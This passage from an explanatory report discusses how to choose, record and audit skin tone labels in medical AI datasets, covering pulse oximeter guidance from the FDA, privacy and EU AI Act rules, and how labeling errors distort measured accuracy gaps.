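The main argument for perceived labels is that people who discriminate by skin color act on what they see, and they rarely know which shade the other person would choose. In a presentation for the FDA, Monk compared years of schooling among Americans aged 25 to 44. The gap between Black and white people was 10.2 months, while the gap between light- and dark-skinned Black people, from a different survey, was 15.4 months. Monk's research suggests that discrimination is one cause of such differences. A study that recorded only pigment might miss how employers and teachers saw its participants.

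Schumann and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the perspective a dataset maker wants to understand. Self-reported labels suit questions about how a system treats people with different identities, while perceived labels suit questions about how it performs on people who look different, including people in computer-generated images, who cannot label themselves. Old medical archives pose much the same practical problem, because the patients often cannot be asked.

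A perceived label depends on who assigns it. A paid worker in the Philippines who sees only a cropped photo of a forearm is a poor substitute for the doctor in California who met the patient. Perception also varies within a single country. Schumann and colleagues cite research in which people's political affiliation influenced how light or dark they thought a biracial candidate's skin was.

Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing annotators who resemble the staff and showing them what the staff saw, including the face. The annotators may then share the staff's racial bias. Researchers need to capture that bias when studying bias in care, but should avoid it when auditing a lesion classifier.

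Perceived labels are necessary when the patients in an archive can't be asked, but that doesn't make the labels accurate. If a hospital can still reach some of its former patients, it has no reason to prefer an annotator's guess about the color of their inner arms to the patients' own reports.

### Which label predicts discrimination and illness

If perception drives unequal treatment, other people's ratings of someone's skin should predict discrimination better than the person's own rating. Monk (2015) could test this in *The Cost of Color* with data from a national survey of African Americans in which both the respondents and the interviewers had rated the respondents' skin.

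Skin tone predicted several forms of discrimination that respondents reported from both white people and other Black people. Respondents' own ratings of their skin tone predicted this discrimination better than interviewers' ratings did. Reported discrimination also predicted depression and worse self-rated health. Health differences by skin tone among African Americans were often as large as, or larger than, those between Black and white people as a whole.

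Monk interprets a person's own skin tone rating as a sign of social status that they have absorbed over a lifetime. On this view, people know roughly how dark others think they are from how others have treated them. The link between self-rated skin tone and reported discrimination could also arise because the same person supplied both answers. Someone who has often faced discrimination may come to think of their skin as darker, or someone who thinks about their skin color a lot may notice more discrimination. Either would strengthen the link without any difference in how dark the person looks to others.

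The comparison also put a single interviewer at a disadvantage. Random error in a rating weakens its correlation with anything else:

expected correlation = true correlation × √reliability

In the General Social Survey, two interviewers' ratings of the same Black respondents had an ICC of only 0.279. Suppose the way people in general see someone's skin has a true correlation of 0.30 with discrimination. One interviewer's rating with a reliability of 0.279 would correlate with discrimination at about 0.16. A self-rating with a reliability of 0.70, near the middle of the range in the Tucson study, would correlate at 0.25 even if its true correlation were also 0.30. Monk's interviewers may have been more consistent, but one stranger's rating is a poor measure of how hundreds of other people see someone.

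In *Self-identified race, socially assigned skin tone, and adult physiological dysregulation*, Cobb, Thomas and colleagues (2016) calculated the allostatic load of 1,186 Black and white adults in Nashville. Allostatic load is an index of wear on the body that combines several biological measurements. Black participants had higher loads on average than white participants. The gap was largest for Black participants whom others had rated as dark-skinned and smallest for those rated light-skinned.

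This result avoids the main weakness of Monk's comparison because the index does not depend on participants' opinions, but poverty could confound it. In the Mexican survey, interviewers saw poorer people as darker than their readings implied. If interviewers in Nashville did the same, and poverty also damages health, perceived skin tone would predict illness partly because it reflects poverty. Cobb and colleagues also compared perceived skin tone with self-identified race, not with a shade that participants chose for themselves.

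Together, the studies give good reason not to rely on race alone, but they do not show that strangers' ratings predict unequal treatment better than people's ratings of themselves. A hospital that wants to study discrimination should collect both kinds of rating and have more than one stranger rate each patient.

### What light does in the skin

When a device shines light into the body, melanin absorbs the light, and neither the patient's identity nor appearance matters directly. A colorimeter is therefore the natural standard for an optical failure, and both Weir and colleagues and Cook and colleagues used one to judge scales that people apply by eye.

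Pigment may not fully explain why pulse oximeter accuracy differs between people with dark and light skin, however. In 2022, expert advisers to the FDA said that low perfusion, meaning weak blood flow where the sensor sits, was one of the factors that explain some of the difference. If patients with dark skin in one hospital also had weaker blood flow, researchers who compared patients by pigment alone would attribute the effects of both to melanin. Researchers therefore have reason to measure blood flow as well, but they still need to measure pigment to separate the two effects.

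An audit of an image classifier should group patients by a reading of their skin, such as one taken from the arm. An arm reading is harder to justify here because a classifier works only from the picture, but the audit is meant to find out which patients the system fails. If the system misses melanomas on dark skin because the camera exposes dark skin badly, those patients are harmed just as much as if the cause were pigment. The auditor should then look at the cameras for an explanation.

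Software that labels photographs automatically lacks this advantage, and it can also leave people out. Schumann and colleagues note that most of these programs must find a face or a person before labeling skin tone, and that if they do this less well for some skin tones, more of the images from those groups will have no label. Suppose a dataset has 100 images of people with dark skin, and the labeling program finds no usable skin in 20 of them. The system under audit fails on 15 of those 20 and on 10 of the other 80. Its true failure rate on dark skin is 25%, but the auditor will see only the 80 labeled images and calculate 12.5%.

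### One group of people, five counts

Lipnick and colleagues made 33,856 assessments of 789 adults, using several methods to sort the same people into light, medium and dark groups. The counts changed with the choice of label.

| How the researchers defined "dark" | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| ITA below −50° | 7% |
| ITA below −30° | 14% |
| Monk shade | 16% |
| Self-identification as Black or African American | 23% |
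| Fitzpatrick type, as perceived by others | 26% |

The highest count is nearly four times the lowest. A study that needed 15% of its participants to have dark skin would meet the target under any of the last three definitions but neither of the first two.

The table also gives a minimum for how often the labels differ for the same person. Even if all of the 14% of participants with an angle below −30° identified as Black, they would make up only part of the 23% who did, so at least 39% of the participants who identified as Black had lighter readings. By the same reasoning, at least 46% of those whom raters considered dark on the Fitzpatrick scale had angles of −30° or above.

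Two methods can also count similar percentages of participants as dark while disagreeing about which participants those are. The 14% from the instrument and the 16% from the Monk scale might be mostly the same people. If only 10% of participants were in both groups, however, 20% would count as dark by at least one method, and the methods would agree on half of them.

Lipnick and colleagues, who include Ellis Monk, conclude that some methods may overestimate a study's diversity. That conclusion is fair for research on pulse oximeters, where pigment is the suspected cause of the error, but it would not be fair for a study of discrimination. If 23% of the participants identify as Black, a colorimeter can't show that figure to be too high.

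### The FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters

The FDA has had to address this dispute in its instructions for manufacturers. Under the rule Monk described to the agency, either two participants or 15% of the pool in a pulse oximeter study had to be "darkly pigmented". Monk asked who qualifies as darkly pigmented, and the counts above show why the answer matters.

Many manufacturers did not mention race, ethnicity or skin color in their FDA clearance summaries. According to Sleep Review, researchers led by a team at Johns Hopkins searched the summaries for 17 related terms. Only 25% of summaries since 2016 contained any of the terms, up from 4.1% before the agency issued its guidance in 2013.

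The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 7, 2025) would replace the 2013 guidance. It describes a laboratory study in which researchers lower the blood oxygen of at least 150 healthy adults under controlled conditions, to as little as 70%, and compare the oximeter's readings with measurements of arterial blood. The study includes at least 3,000 of these paired measurements.

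Each participant gets two labels for the forehead: a Monk shade chosen by eye and an ITA calculated from colorimetry. The next table applies the recommended shares to a study of 150 people.

| Recommendation | Minimum number of people |
|---|---|
| At least 25% of participants in each of Monk 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10 | 38 in each group |
| At least half of the Monk 8–10 group with an ITA of −50° or lower | 19 |
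| At least 40% men and at least 40% women in each group | 16 men and 16 women in a group of 38 |

The FDA's draft guidance separates race and ethnicity from skin tone. Participants or their caregivers report race and ethnicity, and the FDA warns that the Monk scale is not a proxy for either. When it announced the draft, the FDA called the Monk scale subjective and the ITA objective, and said that using both would make skin tone assessment more standardized.

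Each label can also be used to check the other. The draft guidance gives color values for printing the Monk chart, and the ITA formula converts these to about −20° for shade 7 and −55° for shade 8. Skin that exactly matched shade 8, 9 or 10 would therefore have an ITA below −50°. The guidance requires an ITA that low for only half the group, which allows for people whose skin is lighter than the swatch someone chose for them.

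### What an oximeter would have to achieve

The FDA recommends three tests of accuracy. The first limits the overall error across all participants to less than 3%. The other two concern differences in bias, the average amount by which the oximeter reads too high or too low. In the second test, the bias in any two Monk groups should differ by less than 1.5 percentage points when true blood oxygen is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. The third applies the same limits to the change in bias over a 100-degree change in the ITA of the skin that touches the sensor's light source. For a fingertip sensor, researchers would measure ITA on the back of the finger, just below the nail.

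A manufacturer needs statistical evidence that the true difference is within the limit. If the measured difference between two groups is 1.2 points but its confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 1.6, the oximeter has not passed.

The test based on Monk groups could miss a failure on very dark skin. Suppose an oximeter reads 0.4 points too high on light skin, 0.8 on medium brown skin and 2.4 on very dark skin when oxygen levels are above 85%. If everyone in the 8–10 group has very dark skin, the difference from the lightest group is 2.0 points and the oximeter fails. If half of that group has medium brown skin, which the guidance would allow, the group's average bias drops to 1.6 points and the difference to 1.2, so the oximeter passes if the estimate is precise enough. The test based on sensor-site readings is more likely to catch the problem because it does not depend on how anyone grouped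 the participants.

The draft also recommends excluding people whose skin tone is uneven at the forehead or the sensor site. This makes the labels easier to interpret, but the results may not apply to patients with patchy skin.

### Who chooses the Monk shade

The study design in the draft does not specify who should choose the Monk shade. It refers to a "visual assessment", which could be done by a staff member, a panel of raters or perhaps the participant using a mirror. The FDA asks manufacturers to submit their method and encourages them to discuss it with the agency before the study begins.

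The FDA cites Schumann and colleagues as evidence that raters agree closely on the Monk scale. But that research used photographs and did not test one employee with a printed card in a laboratory. The in-person ratings in Rotterdam are closer to the agency's setting, and raters there disagreed mostly at the extremes of the scale.

The choice of rater matters most between shades 7 and 8. A company that has trouble recruiting people with very dark skin has an incentive to count borderline participants as 8. Even without that incentive, raters may be more likely to place a Black participant in the 8–10 group than someone of another race with the same reading. Having participants rate themselves would avoid the company's incentive but introduce the differences that Cook and colleagues found among people rating themselves.

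A simple improvement would be for two trained raters to choose shades independently, without seeing the colorimeter reading or knowing how many more people each group needs. Participants could also rate themselves, so researchers could check whether the result depends on who did the rating.

### Where the guidance stands in late 2026

The FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters is still not final, and even a final version would not be legally binding. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included it on neither of the two priority lists, only on a third list for documents under construction. The agency published its plans for the following fiscal year on October 1, 2026, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalizing the guidance is now a second-tier priority.

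The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists announcements through November 25, and none is a final version of the draft. Manufacturers can still use the draft to plan a study. According to Undark (2025), the agency expects some oximeters already on the market to meet the new criteria without major changes and has proposed publishing a list of those that pass its review.

### Labels for four common tasks

The best label for a task depends on what could be causing the unequal result, and sometimes there are two plausible causes. Suppose a hospital finds that patients with low blood oxygen wait longer for treatment if they have dark skin. The oximeter may read too high on dark skin, so that staff do not notice the problem. Or staff may respond more slowly to patients they see as dark-skinned. Researchers measure pigment at the fingertip, record how staff perceive each patient, and find these average waits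 in minutes:

| | Staff perceive lighter skin | Staff perceive dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Fingertip ITA above −50° | 20 | 30 |
| Fingertip ITA of −50° or lower | 26 | 36 |

Among patients with similar pigment, those whom staff perceive as dark-skinned wait 10 minutes longer. Among patients whom staff perceive alike, those with more pigment wait 6 minutes longer. In this invented example, prejudice and the oximeter both contribute to the delay, and a study with only one label would have mixed their effects together. Even with both labels, if the fingertip readings are unreliable, patients with similar readings will differ in pigment, and some of the oximeter's effect will look like prejudice.

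For a lesion classifier, the best main label is a colorimeter reading of normal skin beside the lesion, where staff can take one. This recommendation rests more on reasoning than on direct evidence, because Weir and colleagues had no such readings to compare with their Monk shades. An auditor with good Monk labels therefore does not need to wait for a colorimeter.

An old archive leaves the least choice about whose label to use, since annotators will have to label most of the images. Self-reports or inner-arm readings from even a small sample of former patients would still help to show whether the annotators tend to rate dark skin too light.

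| Task | Main label | Useful additions | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a lesion classifier | Colorimeter reading beside the lesion, or the median Monk shade from several annotators if nobody can take a reading | Patient's own Monk shade for the same skin | Annotators who can see a face or name may let race influence the shade |
| Testing an optical sensor | ITA where the sensor touches the skin | Forehead ITA and Monk shade; a measure of blood flow | A loose cutoff can fill the "dark" group with medium brown skin |
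| Studying bias in care | Ratings by several staff members, or by similar people who see what staff saw | Patient's own shade and race; ITA if a device could also be at fault | One person's rating is too unreliable to represent how others see the patient |
| Labeling an old archive | Median Monk shade from several annotators | Self-reports or inner-arm readings from patients whom the hospital can still reach | The label may describe the lighting and camera more than the skin |

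## Recording labels, protecting patients and using labels in an audit

Later users of a dataset need to know whether a label of Monk 5 was a patient's own answer, one worker's rating or the median of ten ratings. But the more a dataset records about patients, the easier it is to identify them or guess their race, so dataset makers need to plan documentation and privacy together.

### What to record

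The record should first give the purpose of the labels, then the source of each label and the exact version of the scale. For the Monk scale, this means recording whether people saw the shades on a printed card or a screen, and against what background. For Fitzpatrick type, it means recording the wording of the question or which swatches were used.

Each label also needs a record of the body site, lighting and date, because the same person's label can change with each of them.

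For perceived labels, the dataset should keep every rating with a code for the annotator, state the rule for combining ratings, and describe the annotators' training and background. Barrett and colleagues had participants mark their own skin tone on the scale used for the images, so the team could test whether participants' skin tone affected their ratings. Such details about annotators are also personal, so a project with few annotators should publish them only in broad categories.

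The table shows a complete record for the hypothetical woman with a mole on her forearm, now with four more paid annotators.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Codes | Patient 0412, image 0412-A; only the clinic can link the codes to a name |
| Purpose | Fairness audit of a melanoma classifier; users may not infer race from the labels |
| Photograph | March 3, 2026; outer left forearm; room 2, daylight lamps, no flash; camera model and settings in the image file |
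| Self-reported skin tone | Monk 4; printed card, gray background; skin beside the mole; March 3, 2026 |
| Self-reported sun reaction | Fitzpatrick IV; burn-and-tan questionnaire, English, version 2; March 3, 2026 |
| Perceived label, dermatologist | Fitzpatrick III; match by eye to on-screen swatches, set B; annotator D2; March 20, 2026 |
| Perceived labels, paid annotators | Monk 5 (A07), 4 (A11), 5 (A15), 6 (A18), 5 (A23); median 5; on-screen chart, gray background; April 6–8, 2026 |
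| What annotators saw | Photograph without the face; no name, race or other ratings |
| Annotators' training and background | D2: dermatologist, United States. Others: lay workers in the Philippines and Ghana; two-hour course with example images; own Monk shades in a restricted file |
| Measured label | ITA of 29°, 30° and 31°; median 30° (L* 59.8, b* 17.0); colorimeter model and calibration date; skin beside the mole; March 3, 2026 |
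| Missing answers | None (possible codes: declined, not asked, too ill, no shade fits) |
| Consent | Patient agreed to labeling and to testing of AI systems, but not to public release |
| Version | 1.1; on May 4, 2026, staff corrected the body site from right to left forearm |

Many of these entries, such as the lamps, the chart and the training course, will be the same for hundreds of images, so the clinic can write them once and refer to them by code. The record also shows that the woman's two Fitzpatrick types came from different methods, a questionnaire and a color match.

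### Existing standards for documentation

The closest general standard is STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations for health datasets used in AI. Eighteen cover how to document a dataset, and 11 cover how to use one. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project developed the recommendations through several rounds of voting. The first round had 194 participants, including clinicians, data scientists and members of the public.

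| Topic | STANDING Together | Extra detail needed for skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Explain who assigned the labels and how | Every rating, with an annotator code |
| Changes | Describe any changes and, if possible, provide the original data | The original shade, before anyone merges shades into groups |
| Gaps | Give the share of "unknown", "other" and "prefer not to say", with reasons | A separate code for patients who found no shade that fit |
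| Equipment | Describe devices, sensors and software | Body site, lighting and scale version |
| Consent | State what people learned about the use of their data and whether they agreed | Whether they agreed to skin tone labels in particular |

The recommendations favor self-reports wherever possible for attributes that people assign. This suits race better than skin tone, for which the best source depends on the task, but a team that uses annotators can still follow the recommendations if it explains its method and reasons. The recommendations are also general, which is the more practical limitation. Their examples of relevant attributes include race, ethnicity and caste but not skin tone, so a dataset maker could follow them without recording which arm the label describes.

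Public medical imaging datasets typically lack demographic data, so nobody can check them for bias, according to *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a year of webinars and a workshop with about 50 researchers. Among US brain MRI studies from 2010 to 2020, 77% reported patients' sex, 10% their race and 4% their ethnicity.

Documentation also goes out of date. Some of the creators of CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, helped write a detailed description of it after its release, but the original dataset does not link to that description. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues propose a "living review" that connects datasets with later corrections and additional labels. Their demonstration links 16 skin lesion and chest X-ray datasets to 24 such additions, but it has no system yet for checking the quality of contributions. Skin tone datasets would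 benefit from such links because other teams often add labels or find errors later, as happened with Fitzpatrick17k.

### Consent, refusal and correction

A patient who lets a doctor photograph a mole for treatment has not agreed to have strangers rate their skin color. For new images, the consent form can ask separately about labeling, testing AI systems, training them and releasing the images. Patients should know that refusing will not affect their care. If a dataset maker doesn't know what patients in an old archive agreed to, Alderman and colleagues recommend saying so in the documentation.

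Patients also need a way to correct their records. If a record names the wrong arm, staff should fix it. Patients can also change their self-reported label but not the annotators' ratings, and those who object to the ratings may prefer to withdraw entirely. The consent form should give a deadline for withdrawal, because the clinic cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

Consulting patients before collection starts could prevent some of these disputes. In the University of Leeds' *Making skin colour research more inclusive*, color scientist Kaida Xiao argues that Black communities should be able to influence research questions and how researchers judge improvements. In a labeling project, patients with dark skin could try the form and chart while staff can still change them.

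### Faces and rare combinations

Cropping out the face removes racial cues and helps protect the patient's identity, but it does not make the patient anonymous. A regional clinic may have only one woman in her eighties with skin of Monk shade 9 and a rare lymphoma, and a neighbor could recognize her from those facts alone.

Where such details could identify or endanger someone, Alderman and colleagues recommend publishing totals instead of individual data. Totals show who is in a dataset, but an auditor has to match each patient's label with the system's output for that patient. The hospital could keep the individual labels, run outside systems on its own computers and release only the results for each group. It should withhold results for very small groups, since these could reveal information about individuals.

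### Annotators' pay and comfort

Barrett and colleagues paid online workers $8.50 for a 30-minute task, or $17 an hour. A worker who took 45 minutes would have earned about $11 an hour, so a fixed fee gives workers a reason to rush.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues note that studies that use crowds to label medical images often leave out the workers' motivations and conditions. A dataset's documentation should state the typical hourly pay and whether workers were paid for training. Workers should receive the usual fee for an image they skip, so that they do not lose money by avoiding a disturbing photograph or admitting that they cannot judge one.

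Rating skin tone can make annotators uncomfortable. In the United States, slaveholders gave enslaved people different degrees of power according to skin tone, and discrimination by skin tone continues. Barrett and colleagues therefore asked annotators how comfortable they were with the task. A project could ask the same question in a pilot and let annotators leave with full pay.

### Skin tone labels and race

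Barrett and colleagues found four computer vision papers that used racial categories as a skin tone scale. One had the categories "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks", and another included "Asian-skin". Such labels do not describe a color, and they can lead users to treat each race as having a single skin tone.

Someone could also use real skin tone labels to guess race. The guesses would often be right for a group like the Black and white volunteers in Howard's Maryland study, but a medium shade would be much weaker evidence of race in a clinic with many Latino and South Asian patients.

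Withholding the labels would give patients limited protection, because algorithms can infer race without being trained to, as Alderman and colleagues point out. It would also prevent an audit. A better approach is to store names and birthplaces separately from the labels and release the data under a license that forbids users to infer race.

### Skin tone in European data law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law of the European Union (EU), restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data* lists these categories, which include health data and data revealing racial or ethnic origin, but not skin tone. A skin tone label therefore gets this protection only if it reveals something on the list.

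Whether a shade reveals racial or ethnic origin depends on the context. Under PANELFIT's guidance for researchers, *Special categories of personal data*, the data must reveal it with reasonable certainty. In its example, a man's name, his birthplace in Abidjan and the languages he speaks are together enough. Monk 5 alone would probably not meet this test, but Monk 9 combined with a name and birthplace might. The United Kingdom has a similar law, but its regulator says in *What is special category data?* that its guidance no longer focuses on how certain an inference is.

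Discrimination law gives another reason for caution. *Race, ethnicity, colour and membership of a national minority*, part of a handbook on European non-discrimination law, notes that the EU's Racial Equality Directive does not list color but that color appears inseparable from race or ethnicity. A dataset maker would be wise to treat skin tone labels as sensitive, though discrimination law does not settle their status under privacy law.

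A skin tone label makes little practical difference to how the GDPR treats most medical datasets. Photographs do not automatically belong to a special category of data, according to the GDPR text in DATUREX's *Recital 51*. But a photograph of an identifiable patient's skin disease, stored with a diagnosis, is health data, which is a special category, with or without the label. The dataset maker then needs one of the GDPR's exceptions, such as explicit consent or, under certain conditions, scientific research. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data, but removing the name is not enough if someone could still identify the patient.

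These rules may change. In July 2026, a separate proposal to amend EU data and privacy law was still in the legislative process, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Detecting bias under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has its own rule on using sensitive data to find and correct bias. The rule originally covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with Article 4a, which has been in force since July 27, 2026, and covers providers and deployers (organizations that use a system) of all AI systems and models.

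The use of sensitive data must be "strictly necessary". The European Commission had proposed a looser standard, but lawmakers restored the strict one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for the strict standard in January.

Article 4a has six further conditions. The right-hand column gives their likely consequences for a skin tone audit.

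| Condition | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job | Explain why existing public datasets are not enough |
| Limits on reuse, strong security and measures such as pseudonyms | Replace names with codes and keep the key elsewhere |
| Access only for authorized people, with documentation | Keep a log of who opens the labels |
| No transfer to other parties and no access for them | Get legal advice before sending images to a labeling company |
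| Deletion once the developer has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Keep only group results that do not identify anyone |
| A written explanation of why the data was strictly necessary | Add it to the purpose field |

The duty to delete conflicts with the advice to keep every rating. A developer running a single audit can follow both by keeping the ratings until the audit ends and then deleting them. A public benchmark that researchers will use for years needs a different legal basis, such as explicit consent.

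Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data but does not require every developer to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to do so, and many diagnostic systems will be high-risk because they are medical devices that need an outside assessment. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the 2026 changes delayed the high-risk duties for such products by 12 months, to August 2028, but developers can already use Article 4a to prepare.

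The AI Act also bans systems that sort individuals by biometric data to infer their race. Labeling a medical dataset by skin tone generally falls outside this ban. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) exempt the labeling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28*, the guidelines give the example of sorting medical images by skin or eye color to make diagnosis more accurate. A program that used the labels to guess each patient's race would have a much weaker case for exemption.

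### How labeling errors hide a gap

With skin tone labels, an auditor can compare a system's accuracy across groups, but labeling errors usually make the groups look more alike. Suppose a system diagnoses 900 lighter-skinned patients with 90% accuracy and 100 darker-skinned patients with 70% accuracy, a true gap of 20 percentage points. Suppose also that annotators mistakenly put 10% of the lighter-skinned patients in the darker group and 30% of the darker-skinned patients in the lighter group.

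| | Labeled lighter | Labeled darker |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are lighter | 810 | 90 |
| Patients who are darker | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 840 | 160 |
| Correct diagnoses | 729 + 21 = 750 | 81 + 49 = 130 |
| Apparent accuracy | 89.3% | 81.3% |

The apparent gap is only 8 points. Most of the shrinkage comes from the 90 lighter patients mislabeled as darker, who outnumber the 70 correctly labeled patients in the darker group. The gap would have been 10.5 points if annotators had mislabeled only those 90, and 19.4 points if they had mislabeled only the 30 darker patients. Auditors who study a small group should therefore worry most about patients wrongly included in it.

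The calculation assumes that labeling errors and diagnostic errors are independent within each true group, so that the system is as accurate on mislabeled patients as on correctly labeled patients in the same group. Bad photographs can break this assumption because the same photograph can cause both a labeling error and a diagnostic error.

Suppose the 90 mislabeled lighter patients had dim photographs, and the system diagnosed only 63 of them correctly instead of 81. If its overall accuracy on lighter patients were still 90%, the apparent gap would be 21.4 points, slightly more than the true one. Suppose instead that a flash washed out the photographs of the 30 mislabeled darker patients, and the system diagnosed only 12 of them correctly instead of 21. If its overall accuracy on darker patients were still 70%, the apparent gap would be 1.3 points. The number of labeling errors is the same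 in all these cases, so an auditor cannot tell from the error rate alone how far off the result is.

If independence is reasonable, the auditor can estimate the true gap by checking a random sample from each labeled group with a colorimeter:

true gap = apparent gap / (share of the "darker" group that is darker − share of the "lighter" group that is darker)

Here the shares are 70/160 (43.8%) and 30/840 (3.6%), a difference of 0.402, so the true gap is 8.0/0.402, or 20 points. The correction also widens the 95% confidence interval from about 2–14 points to 4–36 points, even before counting uncertainty in the two shares.

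### Repeating the audit with each label

Auditors who have several kinds of label can compare results for lighter and darker skin using each kind. They should run the AI system once, save its outputs and decide in advance where each scale divides lighter from darker skin. The first comparison should use only patients who have every kind of label, so that differences between the labels' results cannot come from including different patients.

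Suppose the same 1,000 patients also rated themselves. Their answers put 50 lighter patients in the darker group and 10 darker patients in the lighter group. If the colorimeter readings define the true groups and the errors are again independent, the three audits give these results:

| Label source | Patients in darker group | Accuracy, darker group | Accuracy, lighter group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
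| Colorimeter | 100 | 70.0% | 90.0% | 20.0 |
| Patients | 140 | 77.1% | 89.8% | 12.6 |
| Annotators | 160 | 81.3% | 89.3% | 8.0 |

The system does worse on darker skin in all three audits, but the size of the gap differs. The auditor should report all three results with confidence intervals and give most weight to the label that suits the task. It also helps to look at the photographs of patients whose labels differ, because dim or washed-out images would suggest that the errors are not independent.

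Patients with missing labels need a separate check, because leaving them out can hide failures. Alderman and colleagues recommend examining whether a dataset's limitations differ for people recorded as "unknown" or "prefer not to say".

### When the medical labels depend on skin tone

These calculations assume that the correct diagnosis is known, but skin tone can also affect the medical labels. In October 2026, Li and colleagues examined this in SkinCon, a dataset of 3,230 photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, each labeled for the presence or absence of 48 clinical signs. After removing near-duplicates, they had 2,217 photographs, of which 1,176 showed light skin (Fitzpatrick I and II) and 242 showed dark skin (V and VI).

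Within the same disease, annotators marked redness far less often on dark skin than on light skin (odds ratio 0.17, 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.23). For example, if annotators marked redness in 60% of the light-skin photographs of a disease, an odds ratio of 0.17 would mean they marked it in about 20% of the dark-skin ones.

Loss of pigment and excess pigment showed the opposite pattern, with an odds ratio of 4.5 for loss of pigment. Li and colleagues found no clear difference for bumps or scaling, which do not depend on color. This suggests that the problem is specific to color and that annotators were not simply less thorough with dark skin.

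The team then trained a model on the SkinCon labels and tested it on photographs not used in training. Nobody gave the model the patients' skin types, but its predictions had a similar pattern, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for redness. An ordinary accuracy test could miss this. Suppose 100 photographs of dark skin show redness, and annotators mark it in only 60. A model that marks redness in the same 60 will score 100% against their labels, although it has missed 40 cases.

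Software for finding label errors did not reliably find missing redness labels in SkinCon. Li and colleagues tested whether three detection methods could find photographs in which SkinCon recorded no redness but a separate caption, checked by dermatologists, mentioned it. The best method reached an AUC of 0.65, while a simple rule based only on how often SkinCon records redness for each disease reached 0.72. The rule may have had an advantage, because dermatologists might mention redness when they expect it from the diagnosis.

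One detection method could make the labels worse. It flagged "redness present" labels about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, and "redness absent" labels about half as often. Anyone who accepted its suggestions without checking them would tend to remove "redness present" labels from images of dark skin.

The study does not prove that annotators missed redness. If they had, the captions for photographs that SkinCon marked as having no redness should have mentioned it more often on dark skin than on light skin. Li and colleagues could not confirm this, but they had only 109 suitable photographs, and the dermatologists who checked the captions saw the same images as the annotators. Photographs of the same disease can also differ in stage or treatment. The extra pigment labels may partly reflect a real difference, because dark skin more often darkens after inflammation.

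Missed redness is still a plausible explanation, since inflamed dark skin often looks violet or dusky instead of red. Li and colleagues recommend describing signs this way in the annotators' instructions and comparing how often annotators mark each sign on light and dark skin within the same disease. A clinic collecting new images could also have the examining doctor record whether the skin is inflamed, because warmth and tenderness do not show in a photograph.
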